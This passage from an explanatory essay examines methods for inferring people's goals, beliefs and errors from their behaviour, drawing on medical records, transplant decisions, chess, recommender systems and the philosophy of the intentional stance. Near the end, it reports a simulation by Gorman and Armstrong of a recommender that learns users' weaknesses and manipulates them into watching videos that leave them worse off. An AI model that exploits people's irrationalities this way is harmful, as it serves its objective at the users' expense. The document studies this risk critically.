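| Carriers of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's | 8.75% | 19.3% |
| Signs of impairment or dementia at the first visit | 9.26% | 26.1% |
| Women | 7.19% | 17.6% |
| Men | 5.97% | 19.8% |

The table has no margins of error, but the numbers of patients allow a rough estimate. The overall 6.52% corresponds to 106 people, which gives a 95% range of about 5.3% to 7.7%. If women and men really had the same rate, a gap as large as the one in the table would still appear about one time in three. The rate for non-carriers works out at about 4.6%, and the gap between them and carriers is unlikely to be due to chance. These estimates treat the fitted model as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

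The figures for women and men also conflict with another table in the same appendix. The rates above imply that women received about half of the late diagnoses, but the other table gives their share as 39%, which would make late diagnoses more common among men. Until someone explains the difference, neither figure is a good reason to review how a hospital treats women.

### How optimistic were the doctors?

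Jarrett and colleagues used the same records to infer how far doctors' beliefs depart from a neutral picture of the disease and its tests. They set the reward themselves, subtracting 1 for a scan and adding 2.5 for reaching more than 90% certainty about the patient's condition. They then inferred $\beta$, which is higher when doctors are less optimistic and closer to neutral.

The size of $\beta$ is hard to interpret directly, so the last column below shows how much it raises the odds of a picture that improves the doctor's prospects by 1, the price of one scan. The increase is $e^{1/\beta} - 1$.

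| Patients | Inferred $\beta$ | Increase in the odds of the more encouraging picture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 30% |
| ApoE4 carriers | 601.74 | 0.17% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.11% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.04% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that doctors are significantly less optimistic about the last three groups, and especially about older patients. But the differences among these three groups are negligible. A doctor with any of the three values of $\beta$ is practically neutral, and changing $\beta$ from 600 to 2,265 would hardly affect what she does. Because these differences in $\beta$ have so little effect on behaviour, the records provide little evidence about its exact value.

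The gap between 3.86 and the other values could matter, but Jarrett and colleagues give no margins of error for any of them. Their algorithm produces a range of plausible values, which they plotted for the simulated doctors. For real patients they give only single numbers, so a reader cannot check whether the difference is significant. They also compare women with all patients, almost half of whom are women. A comparison with men would be more informative.

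Jarrett and colleagues say that these attitudes fit medical knowledge about who is at risk. Their explanation seems to confuse optimism about the tests, which their model measures, with optimism about the patient's health. Carriers' higher risk of developing Alzheimer's does not explain why doctors would expect less from their tests.

The fixed reward could also produce a difference between groups in the doctors' estimated limits, including their optimism. If doctors care less about reaching certainty in very old patients, perhaps because it would not change the treatment, they will order scans differently for them. Because the reward in the model is the same for every group, this difference can only appear in the estimates of the doctors' limits.

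One of the two analyses found that doctors have nearly neutral beliefs about older patients, which is close to the ideal, while the other found that doctors diagnose these patients late more often than average. Both could be true, since the methods measure different things, but a hospital could not tell from them whether its older patients were getting better or worse care than the rest.

### Did the doctors choose the scans?

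Both analyses assume that a doctor decided whether to order each scan. But ADNI is a research study, and its *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Protocol* (2005) scheduled MRI scans in advance for everyone in the first phase. Participants with dementia had scans at the start and after 6, 12 and 24 months. Healthy participants also had one at 36 months, and those with mild impairment also had them at 18 and 36 months. Almost every visit that included a symptom rating also included a scan.

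In this phase, a missing scan probably meant a missed appointment, a poor image or a gap in the database. INTERPOLE would treat it as a doctor's decision and infer a belief to explain it.

ADNI's first phase planned for 800 participants, fewer than half of the 1,737, and later phases had different rules. *Estimating individual trajectories of structural and cognitive decline in mild cognitive impairment* reports that visit frequencies and scanning protocols varied between phases. In the second main phase, new participants still had to be willing to undergo all the test procedures, including brain imaging. From May 2014, according to *Participant and study partner prediction and identification of cognitive impairment*, participants who had progressed to impairment or dementia came every year, and those with normal cognition every two years. The six-month rule would exclude visits this far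 apart, but the change shows that a patient's diagnosis could affect the schedule without any decision by the patient's own doctor.

The protocol also casts doubt on the finding about ApoE4. In the first phase, ADNI did not give the genetic results to the clinics or the participants, so the doctors could not have been reacting to the study's gene test. They might have reacted to something that often goes with the gene, such as worse symptoms or a family history of dementia.

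ADNI has better evidence for judging whether a diagnosis was late. Under its protocol, clinicians recorded a diagnostic summary at each full visit, and the study had a procedure for confirming when someone had progressed to impairment or dementia. Investigators could test INTERPOLE's labels against these records by checking whether the patients it marked as diagnosed late received their recorded diagnosis later than others with similar symptoms.

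### What transplant centres learn from experience

The second set of records covers real decisions by doctors at transplant centres about whether to accept a donor liver for a patient. Centres reject many offers, for example because the organ is in poor condition or seems a bad match. Chan and colleagues studied these decisions in American data from the United Network for Organ Sharing.

The inverse online learning method infers how much benefit a centre thinks a transplant would bring and how experience changes that opinion.

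1. A list of numbers, called the memory, summarises the centre's past offers, decisions and outcomes.
2. A neural network turns the memory into a weight for each feature of an offer, such as how sick the patient is.
3. The perceived benefit of accepting is the weighted sum of the features.
4. The centre accepts with a probability that rises with the perceived benefit.
5. A second network updates the memory with the decision and its outcome.

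If $\tilde\tau$ is the perceived benefit, the probability of accepting is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\tilde\tau-c))},$$

where $c$ is the centre's threshold and $k$ measures how consistently the centre applies it. Suppose a centre gives a weight of 0.1 to each point of a patient's sickness score and −0.04 to each year of the donor's age. For a patient with a score of 30 and a donor aged 50, the perceived benefit is 3 − 2 = 1. With $k=2$ and $c=0$, the centre accepts with probability 0.88. If a patient then dies after receiving an older liver and the weight on age becomes −0.05, the perceived benefit of the same offer falls to 0.5 and the probability to 0.73.

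A neural network learns the update from the data instead of following Bayes' rule, so the model can represent a centre that overreacts to recent deaths. Because the memory does not include the current offer, it has to represent the centre's general views.

The method relies on three assumptions.

- **Mutual observability:** the records contain everything the decision-maker knew when choosing, and nothing else.
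- **Perceived optimality:** the decision-maker chooses the action that seems likely to produce the best outcome, or is at least more likely to choose an action the better it seems.
- **Continual adaptation:** the way of choosing may change with experience.

Chan and colleagues say that the first two assumptions are generally impossible to verify. The third is hardly a restriction, since it also allows a centre that never changes. They defend the second by arguing that a doctor who broke it would have to be malicious. That seems too strong, because a surgeon might turn down a liver without malice if the patient doesn't want it or another patient needs it more. In the model, either refusal would count as a low opinion of the transplant. The second assumption also excludes doctors who try something to learn from it, though that is probably rare in transplantation.

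### What the liver records show

The clearest finding is that the MELD score, a measure of how sick a liver patient is, mattered less to clinicians in the years after it came into use in 2002. According to the fitted model, it was at first the main consideration in accepting an offer, but its weight fell and then levelled off. Chan and colleagues explain that clinicians became reluctant to rely on a single score, and that some turned down offers for very sick patients in the hope of a better match.

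They support this with an earlier study, which found that 84% of patients who died while waiting had a MELD score of at least 15 and had previously declined an offer. This shows that sick patients often went without livers they could have had, but we would need comparable figures from different years to show that the score mattered less than it had before.

The model also describes how centres react to outcomes. After a centre rejected an offer and the patient did badly, it became less likely to reject the next one, and the shift was larger than after a good outcome. One would expect this from people who learn from their mistakes. However, the model uses the length of the patient's survival to update the memory before the next offer, when a centre cannot yet know that a patient will live for ten years. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision,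 which limits the problem without removing it.

The records also combine the decisions of everyone at a centre, so a change in the inferred weights could mean that its doctors learned something or that new doctors arrived with different views. Chan and colleagues say the method would work equally well for individual clinicians if the data identified them.

To test the model, they compared how well several methods predicted decisions they had held back. Guessing would score 0.50.

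| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Estimate the true benefit and accept when it is high | 0.553 |
| Cloned policy, linear and fixed over time | 0.798 |
| Cloned policy, neural network fixed over time | 0.803 |
| Inverse online learning | 0.824 |

Inverse online learning predicted best, but a fixed linear rule came close, so most of what the model can predict does not depend on learning. The rest may not depend on learning from outcomes either. Fitting a separate linear rule to each two-year period of data would help test this. If those rules predicted as well as inverse online learning, the changes in decisions over time could come from new guidelines or new staff, and memory of past patients would explain nothing extra.

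### True effects and perceived effects

The first row of that table is an adaptation of counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning, which Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, introduced to explain what doctors are trying to achieve. Suppose a doctor is treating a tumour with a drug that has side effects. The method describes her reward as

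$$R(h,a) = w_u\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid h,a] + w_z\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid h,a],$$

where $U$ is the size of the tumour and $Z$ the severity of the side effects that would follow action $a$, given the patient's history $h$. Both weights should be negative. If $w_u$ is the larger in size, Bica and colleagues say that the doctor treats aggressively, since she cares more about shrinking the tumour than about avoiding side effects. The comparison depends on the units of $U$ and $Z$, so it is probably safer to compare two doctors' weights than to interpret one doctor's in isolation.

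The method first estimates what would happen to each patient with and without the treatment. As in the sepsis records, sicker patients may receive different treatment, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients would be misleading. Bica and colleagues correct for this, but the correction works only if the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. The records must also include both treated and untreated patients for each kind of case. If doctors always treat large tumours, the records contain no evidence of what happens to large tumours without treatment.

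The method then searches for weights much as Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning does, with the predicted outcomes as features. It has no simulator in which to try a policy, so it calculates the policy's feature totals step by step from the records:

$$\mu(h,a) = \phi(h,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\mu(h',a')].$$

Here $\phi(h,a)$ contains the predicted outcomes of the current action, and $h'$ and $a'$ are the next history and action. The calculation allows the doctor's choices to depend on the patient's whole history, which earlier methods that worked from records alone did not.

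Chan and colleagues object that this method assumes doctors perceive the true effects of their treatments. Suppose a drug reduces a tumour by 4 units and adds 2 units of side effects, and a doctor is indifferent between treating and waiting. The method will infer that she minds a unit of side effects twice as much as a unit of tumour. But if she thinks the drug removes only 2 units of tumour, she minds them equally, and the method overstates her concern about side effects because she underestimates the drug.

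Bica and colleagues say they describe only how doctors effectively behave and don't assume that doctors calculate these effects. This is a reasonable defence of the weights as a summary of behaviour. It would not justify telling a doctor that she worries too much about side effects, because that criticism assumes she knows what the drug does.

Inverse online learning, by contrast, assumes that doctors want the best outcome and infers what they think their treatments do. If a surgeon rejects many usable livers, inverse online learning will attribute this to her underestimating the benefits of transplants, while counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning will attribute it to something else that she values.

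In the adapted version, survival was the only outcome, so the method had no preferences to infer and assumed that centres accept whenever the estimated benefit is high. The other methods could all adjust to the centres' decisions. The method's poor score of 0.553 suggests that acceptances have little to do with the estimated gain in survival. Centres may misjudge the gain, they may have other aims, or the estimates may be wrong, but the score does not show which explanation is right.

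Surgeons could help to separate these explanations by writing down, at the time of each offer, how long they expect the patient to live with the liver and without it. If their predictions matched the perceived benefits that the model inferred from their decisions, this would be much stronger evidence for the model than another small improvement in predicting those decisions.

Outside medicine, similar checks are sometimes easier. Straub and colleagues could compare a bean-bag thrower's inferred expectation with the known distances of the targets. In professional tennis, the result of every point is on record, so researchers can measure how well each kind of serve works. It is harder to establish whether a player misjudges his serves, as the inferred beliefs imply, and asking him would again be a good start.

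## When can a description of behaviour be turned into advice?

Suppose the hospital has a flawless description of the doctor, which gives the right probability for everything she might do with any patient. It still doesn't know what she should do differently. Christiano makes this argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he considers an investigator who knows what a person would do in every situation, but he also gives the investigator unlimited computing power. He calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes all the practical difficulties, but he thinks the problem of working out even roughly what the person wants is still wide open in general.

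A more accurate model of the doctor is always better if the hospital only wants to copy her. But even a perfectly accurate model just reproduces her decisions. To improve on them, a program also needs a way to identify her mistakes, which accuracy can't provide. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". He doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

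He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doesn't expect this to work for designing a city or running a company. Alternatively, a program can learn from records of outcomes which actions worked, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count.

### Copies that beat the original

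A formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. 86% of these formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. The gain was small but fairly robust. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

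His explanation is that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge the same profile differently on different days. A formula always gives the same answer. The gain from replacing a person with their formula is

$$\Delta = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

$R_s$ (average 0.77) is the correlation between the psychologist's judgments and the formula that copies them, and $R_e$ (0.46) is the correlation between the best possible formula and the diagnoses. $G$ (0.68) measures how closely the two formulas agree. $C$ (0.08) measures whether the psychologist's departures from the copy reflect real information about the patients. Imperfect consistency lowers the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.072, and their departures from the copy raise it by about 0.046. If $C$ were large enough, the copy would be less accurate than the psychologist, because it would discard good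 judgment along with the inconsistency.

Goldberg's method improves on the psychologists by treating every departure from their usual weights as a mistake, which is already a very crude model of their errors. A perfectly accurate model would also have reproduced the judgements they made on bad days, so the result doesn't refute Christiano.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether such formulas capture an expert's wisdom. He compared them with formulas whose weights were random in size but correct in sign, and with formulas that weighted every score equally. The table shows the average correlations between predictions and actual outcomes.

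| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

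Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, and equal weights did better in every study. So the experts contributed by knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but their sense of how much each fact matters added little or nothing.

Dawes knew of one published exception, a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed figures and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. But predictions based only on the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time, so a bank would have gained more from using that ratio than from modelling its loan officers.

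### A chess program that outplays its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in chess. They trained programs to predict the next move in human games, using only games by players up to a maximum rating. The program trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a program choose its most likely move nearly every time. At a temperature of 1, the program chooses each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can't beat the best player if each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. Its expected result is then the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best of them. This is close to a formal version of Christiano's claim.

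Choosing the most likely move amounts to a majority vote among the players. Weak players blunder often, but they don't all make the same mistake in the same position, so their blunders are outvoted. Low temperature, which favours the most likely moves, raised the program's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions.

The program that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not beat them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that the same isn't true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. They found less variety in the moves of the stronger group, which fits this explanation. However, they could measure variety only in common positions, which are rare in the middle of a game.

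### Errors that everyone shares

Variety matters because averaging people's estimates reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. Suppose several doctors estimate a patient's chance of having a disease. They all overestimate it by 10 percentage points because they learned from the same outdated textbook, and each also has an independent random error of typically 12 points. One doctor's typical total error is $\sqrt{10^2+12^2}$, or about 15.6 points. Averaging nine doctors' estimates cuts the random part to $12/\sqrt{9}=4$ points and the total to about 10.8. Averaging a million doctors' estimates would still leave a total error of about 10 points.

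Voting can make a shared error worse. If 101 doctors independently diagnose an ordinary case, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. But if an unusual form of the disease misleads most of them, so that each has only a 40% chance, the majority's chance falls to about 2%.

The same can happen with a single person. By the hospital's standard, testing again at a lead of two is worth slightly more than declaring a diagnosis. If a doctor usually tests again but declares one time in ten because she is tired, a copy that always takes her most common action will do better than she does. If she usually declares and tests again one time in ten, the copy will do slightly worse. The hospital can't tell from a record of her actions whether its copy is better or worse than she is.

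*Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a guide to inferring experts' forecasting rules, describes a case in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert closely matched their ratings. But the model had little relation to the actual yield, because the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. The model revealed the rule the experts were using, but yield data were needed to show that the rule was wrong.

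Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the effect of independent errors with invented facts about fictional people and places. They trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had 20% of the facts right. At low temperature, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the right answer recurred while the wrong ones varied. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so choosing the most common answer won't always work.

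Even without a vote, an exact imitation of a group can outdo all its members if they mostly answer questions in their own fields. Suppose half of all questions concern law and half medicine, and a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If both answer equally many questions in both fields, a model that copies the pair faithfully is also right 60% of the time. But if nine out of ten answers in each field come from the expert in that field, the model is right (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 84% of the time. A model might also combine facts known to different people. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, the model may be able to give the birthplace of the book's author.

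None of these routes requires anyone to infer what people want, but they have limits. Zhang and colleagues say that removing noise gives no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot.

### Predicting clicks and hoping for preferences

Many commercial systems learn from behaviour without an agreed measure of success like winning in chess, and their makers hope that predicting what people do will reveal what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with an imaginary smart pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

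Kleinberg and colleagues use the term *inversion problem* for cases where the designer's goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine commander can't calculate distance from an echo's return time without knowing how fast sound travels in water. Similarly, a designer can infer little about someone's preferences from a click without a theory of how preferences lead to clicks, and collecting more clicks doesn't provide that theory.

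Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, ranked posts from friends of another race lower. In India, it did the same to posts from friends of another religion. This pattern held after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content, and in surveys users valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is because people choose friends deliberately but scroll through posts almost automatically. In a related laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

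The problem also affects programs that copy experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no program for automating medical judgments that allows for fatigue. The training data usually don't record how long the radiologist had been working. Sampling at low temperature might remove some of these errors, since they vary from one radiologist to another. It would not stop a robot baseball umpire trained on human calls from learning the wrong strike zone, because human umpires collectively call strikes in an irregular oval instead of the rectangle in the rulebook.

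Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Designers can compare a more automatic behaviour, such as clicking on an article, with a less automatic one, such as reading it to the end. A large gap between the two suggests a temptation. Designers can also survey a small sample of users to learn how clicks relate to satisfaction, then apply the result to everyone else. Search engines already make a similar correction for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of the page, which makes a click on the top result weaker evidence that it was useful.

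It is hard to know when to stop correcting for bias in behaviour. Suppose a bias against some friends' posts is 20% in clicks and 10% in comments, which people write more deliberately. In fully deliberate choices it might be 8% or zero, and we can't tell which from the data. Surveys don't fully solve this, because someone who says they want fewer celebrity stories may be describing the person they would like to be. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their remedies still seem worthwhile, since even a partial correction is an improvement.

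### Guessing at motives

Some researchers now ask language models to infer people's motives directly. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the inversion problem as the reason for doing so. Its system takes screenshots of everything a person does on a computer for several days. A language model turns these into plain observations, such as which programs the person used. It then groups observations that form a pattern or seem to conflict, suggests a motive for each group, and combines the motives from different days in the same way. One observation can support several motives, which lets the system connect events that have nothing obvious in common.

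One participant checked likes on Instagram, rankings in programming contests and other people's salaries. The system connected these habits and inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew about each habit but had never connected them.

Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Inferred motives scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, while statements from an earlier system that mostly reports facts scored −0.37. The motives scored 1.30 for accuracy and the factual statements 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the motives were deeper without being less accurate, because the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. With so few people, that is weak evidence of no difference, especially since a gap this large would occur by chance only 8% of the time.

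People also tend to accept general descriptions of their personality as accurate. In a stricter test, participants would try to pick out the motives the system had inferred for them from a set that included motives it had inferred for others.

In another test, 12 people rated actions that an AI assistant proposed to take for them, on a scale from 1 to 7. Actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on details of the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the elaborate grouping was necessary, because the comparison assistant had no general picture of the user.

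The errors illustrate Christiano's point. The system detected that cooking with friends took time away from one participant's research, and treated this as a problem. The participant agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that he should cook less. The description was accurate, but the advice was wrong because the system had added an assumption about which activity was the mistake. Another participant found that the system had drawn conclusions about her character from her spring break.

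### Correcting people's answers

Economists and decision analysts have their own method for separating preferences from mistakes. They identify a bias, work out how it distorts a person's choices, and reverse the distortion. They treat what is left as the person's true preference.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, apply this to the questions advisers use to measure how much people value different outcomes. Suppose a patient can expect to live for 14 years without an operation. With the operation, she will live for 40 years if it succeeds and die at once if it fails. An adviser can use two standard methods to place the value of 14 years, $u$, on a scale from 0 for immediate death to 1 for 40 years.

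- **Certainty equivalence:** the adviser describes a gamble with a 50% chance of 40 years and a 50% chance of immediate death, and asks how many certain years would be just as good. If she says 14, their value is 0.5.
- **Probability equivalence:** the adviser offers 14 certain years and asks what chance of 40 years would make the gamble just as good. If she says 67%, the value of 14 years is 0.67.

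Under expected utility theory, the standard norm for risky choices, the two answers should agree, but in practice they differ systematically. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain that decision analysts traditionally assume expected utility both when they calculate the best decision and when they interpret people's answers. But people's answers often violate the theory, which distorts the values that advisers infer from them.

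Prospect theory offers an explanation. When the adviser offers her 14 certain years, the patient may start to regard them as hers, and see death as a loss. If losses count double for her, she is indifferent when

$$p(1-u) = 2(1-p)u.$$

With $u=0.5$, this gives $p=2/3$, which is the 67% she named. An adviser who knows about the doubling can work backwards from 67% to 0.5, and the two methods then agree. This case is simplified, since prospect theory also allows for distorted probabilities. In an experiment, the corrections that Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed removed the discrepancy between the methods.

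The correction can reverse the advice. If the operation succeeds 60% of the time, it is worth 0.6 on this scale. The patient should refuse it if 14 years are worth the uncorrected value of 0.67, but accept it if they are worth the corrected value of 0.5.

The agreement between methods is good evidence that the correction describes how people answer, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is what the patient really wants, because raising the certainty-equivalence answer to 0.67 would make the methods agree just as well. Her dread of losing 14 good years may be a passing effect of the question, or she might still feel it after a month's thought. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their corrected values when an adviser can't discuss the biases with the person. When the adviser can, asking the patient seems much safer than applying a formula.

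### Is there a true preference underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the whole approach. They argue that it tacitly treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists use psychology to explain the shell but assume that the inner agent is rational. If no such agent exists, removing the distortions may not leave a preference behind. If Bell and colleagues are right that adviser and client build preferences together, the patient may have no settled view on 14 years against 40 until somebody asks her. Christiano, who has a similar worry, thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what people really want was never well defined than to answer it.

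*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. The paper distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An adviser can notice that the patient's two answers conflict and help her resolve it without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside her. This seems a good reply to the charge of bad psychology. But consistency alone isn't enough to decide between 0.5 and 0.67, just as it wasn't enough to decide between the two cancer treatments in the experiment on survival and death figures.

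Some writers use the language of purified preferences without holding the view under attack. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman and acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Thoma (2020), discussing a book by Sugden, calls the critique powerful and describes the problem it leaves for welfare economists. They wanted to avoid paternalism by letting people's choices define what is good for them, but this is difficult when those choices change with details that don't seem to matter.

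*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the competing approaches differ mainly in whether they get from choices to welfare by assuming that what is good for a person shouldn't depend on the context or that the consumer is sovereign. An adviser who insists that context shouldn't matter may have to overrule some of a patient's choices. Insisting on consumer sovereignty instead may mean accepting that the patient wants an operation on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday because the question was different.

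### Helping someone who misjudges the controls

Advice is easier to justify when the mistake is a false belief about something others can check, such as the accuracy of the doctor's test.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a system that automatically corrects for false beliefs. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game that most of them found very hard. They tended to play as if gravity were weaker than it was, so they crashed.

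1. It records people playing towards landing sites that it already knows.
2. It finds the laws of motion under which their actions would have been nearly ideal, and treats these as the players' beliefs about the game.
3. When a player presses a button, it works out where the player expects the craft to go, and fires whichever engine will bring it closest to that place in the real game.

If $a^h$ is the player's action and $s'$ the next state, the last step chooses

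$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D\big(T_{\text{player}}(s'\mid s,a^h)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a')\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and each $T$ gives the probabilities of what happens next. The system doesn't need to know where the player wants to land, only where they are trying to go in the next moment.

With this help, players landed much more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Nobody can observe the players' beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that they inferred those beliefs correctly. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%. A slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes, so a fair comparison would include help that only slows the craft down.

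As in the tennis research, the method needs known goals to infer beliefs. With only one landing site, any action could be explained by a belief that the action would take the player straight there. In a simulated maze, another method that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known goals. A hospital would therefore need some cases in which it was sure what the doctor wanted. Practice cases with an agreed score might be enough.

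### When a system knows people's weaknesses

An opponent could use the inferred beliefs that help a player land to make that player crash. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system that learns people's irrationalities can exploit those people without giving them anything useful in return.

They simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's preferences, and another five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, suit the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user watches to the end is

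$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gains $10-100\Delta_R^2$ from watching, compared with zero for doing something else, so the tricks themselves are worth nothing to them.

A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77% of their videos, but left them worse off by about 2.4 a day. Another with the same knowledge always picked the video that best matched the user's preferences. Its users finished only 46% of their videos but gained about 3 a day.

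In the formula, a 77% chance of watching corresponds to $\Delta_R^2+\Delta_p^2$ of about 0.26. If the recommender splits this evenly between preferences and tricks, $\Delta_R^2$ is 0.13 and the user loses 3 on each video they finish. The loss depends on how much Gorman and Armstrong assume the user's time is worth. If watching were worth 5 more, the manipulative recommender would leave the user slightly better off, but still much worse off than the other recommender.

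They also tried recommenders that were given partial information at the start. One given only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, but it learned the user's weaknesses from what they watched, and its recommendations became worse for them. One given only the weaknesses began by exploiting them fully and became less harmful as it learned the preferences. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and deduce their values from their behaviour.

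Withholding a model of people's mistakes is hard if Christiano is right that nobody can separate values from behaviour without one. In the simulation, withholding it also only delayed the harm, because every recommender designed to maximise viewing reached much the same outcome. The helpful recommender also had information about the user's weaknesses, but did no harm with it because it had a different objective. Similarly, a smart pantry with data on its owner's weakness for Doritos could keep the bags small or fill the shelves, depending on whether its maker earns more from contented owners or from selling snacks.

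## When does it make sense to say that an AI agent has a goal?

The manipulative recommender that Gorman and Armstrong simulated seems to have the goal of keeping people watching. They wrote that objective into the program, so nobody has to infer it. A language model has no line of code that states its goal. Its developers train it on text and then on feedback, and its users give it tasks. This leaves open whether it has a goal or has only received instructions.

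### Three ways to predict a machine

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. If the clock is full of liquid helium, Dennett recommends returning to the physical stance. The third strategy, the *intentional stance*, has four steps.

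1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

A player who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can still predict that it won't take her knight if doing so would later lose it a rook, by assuming that it wants to win and will see the threat. Dennett holds that if such assumptions reliably predict much of a thing's behaviour, it really does have beliefs and desires, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

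This may count too many things as having goals. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) points out that any object qualifies if people can usefully predict it by assuming that it behaves rationally. Dennett himself applies the strategy to thermostats, and even to lightning, which his electrician described as wanting to find the best way to ground. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter condition, that the goal must unite behaviour that no single mechanical description covers. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. A physiologist would probably find nothing that all these movements share and its other movements lack, except that they serve the goal of getting food. A thermostat has one switch that responds to one quantity, so a mechanical description covers everything it does.

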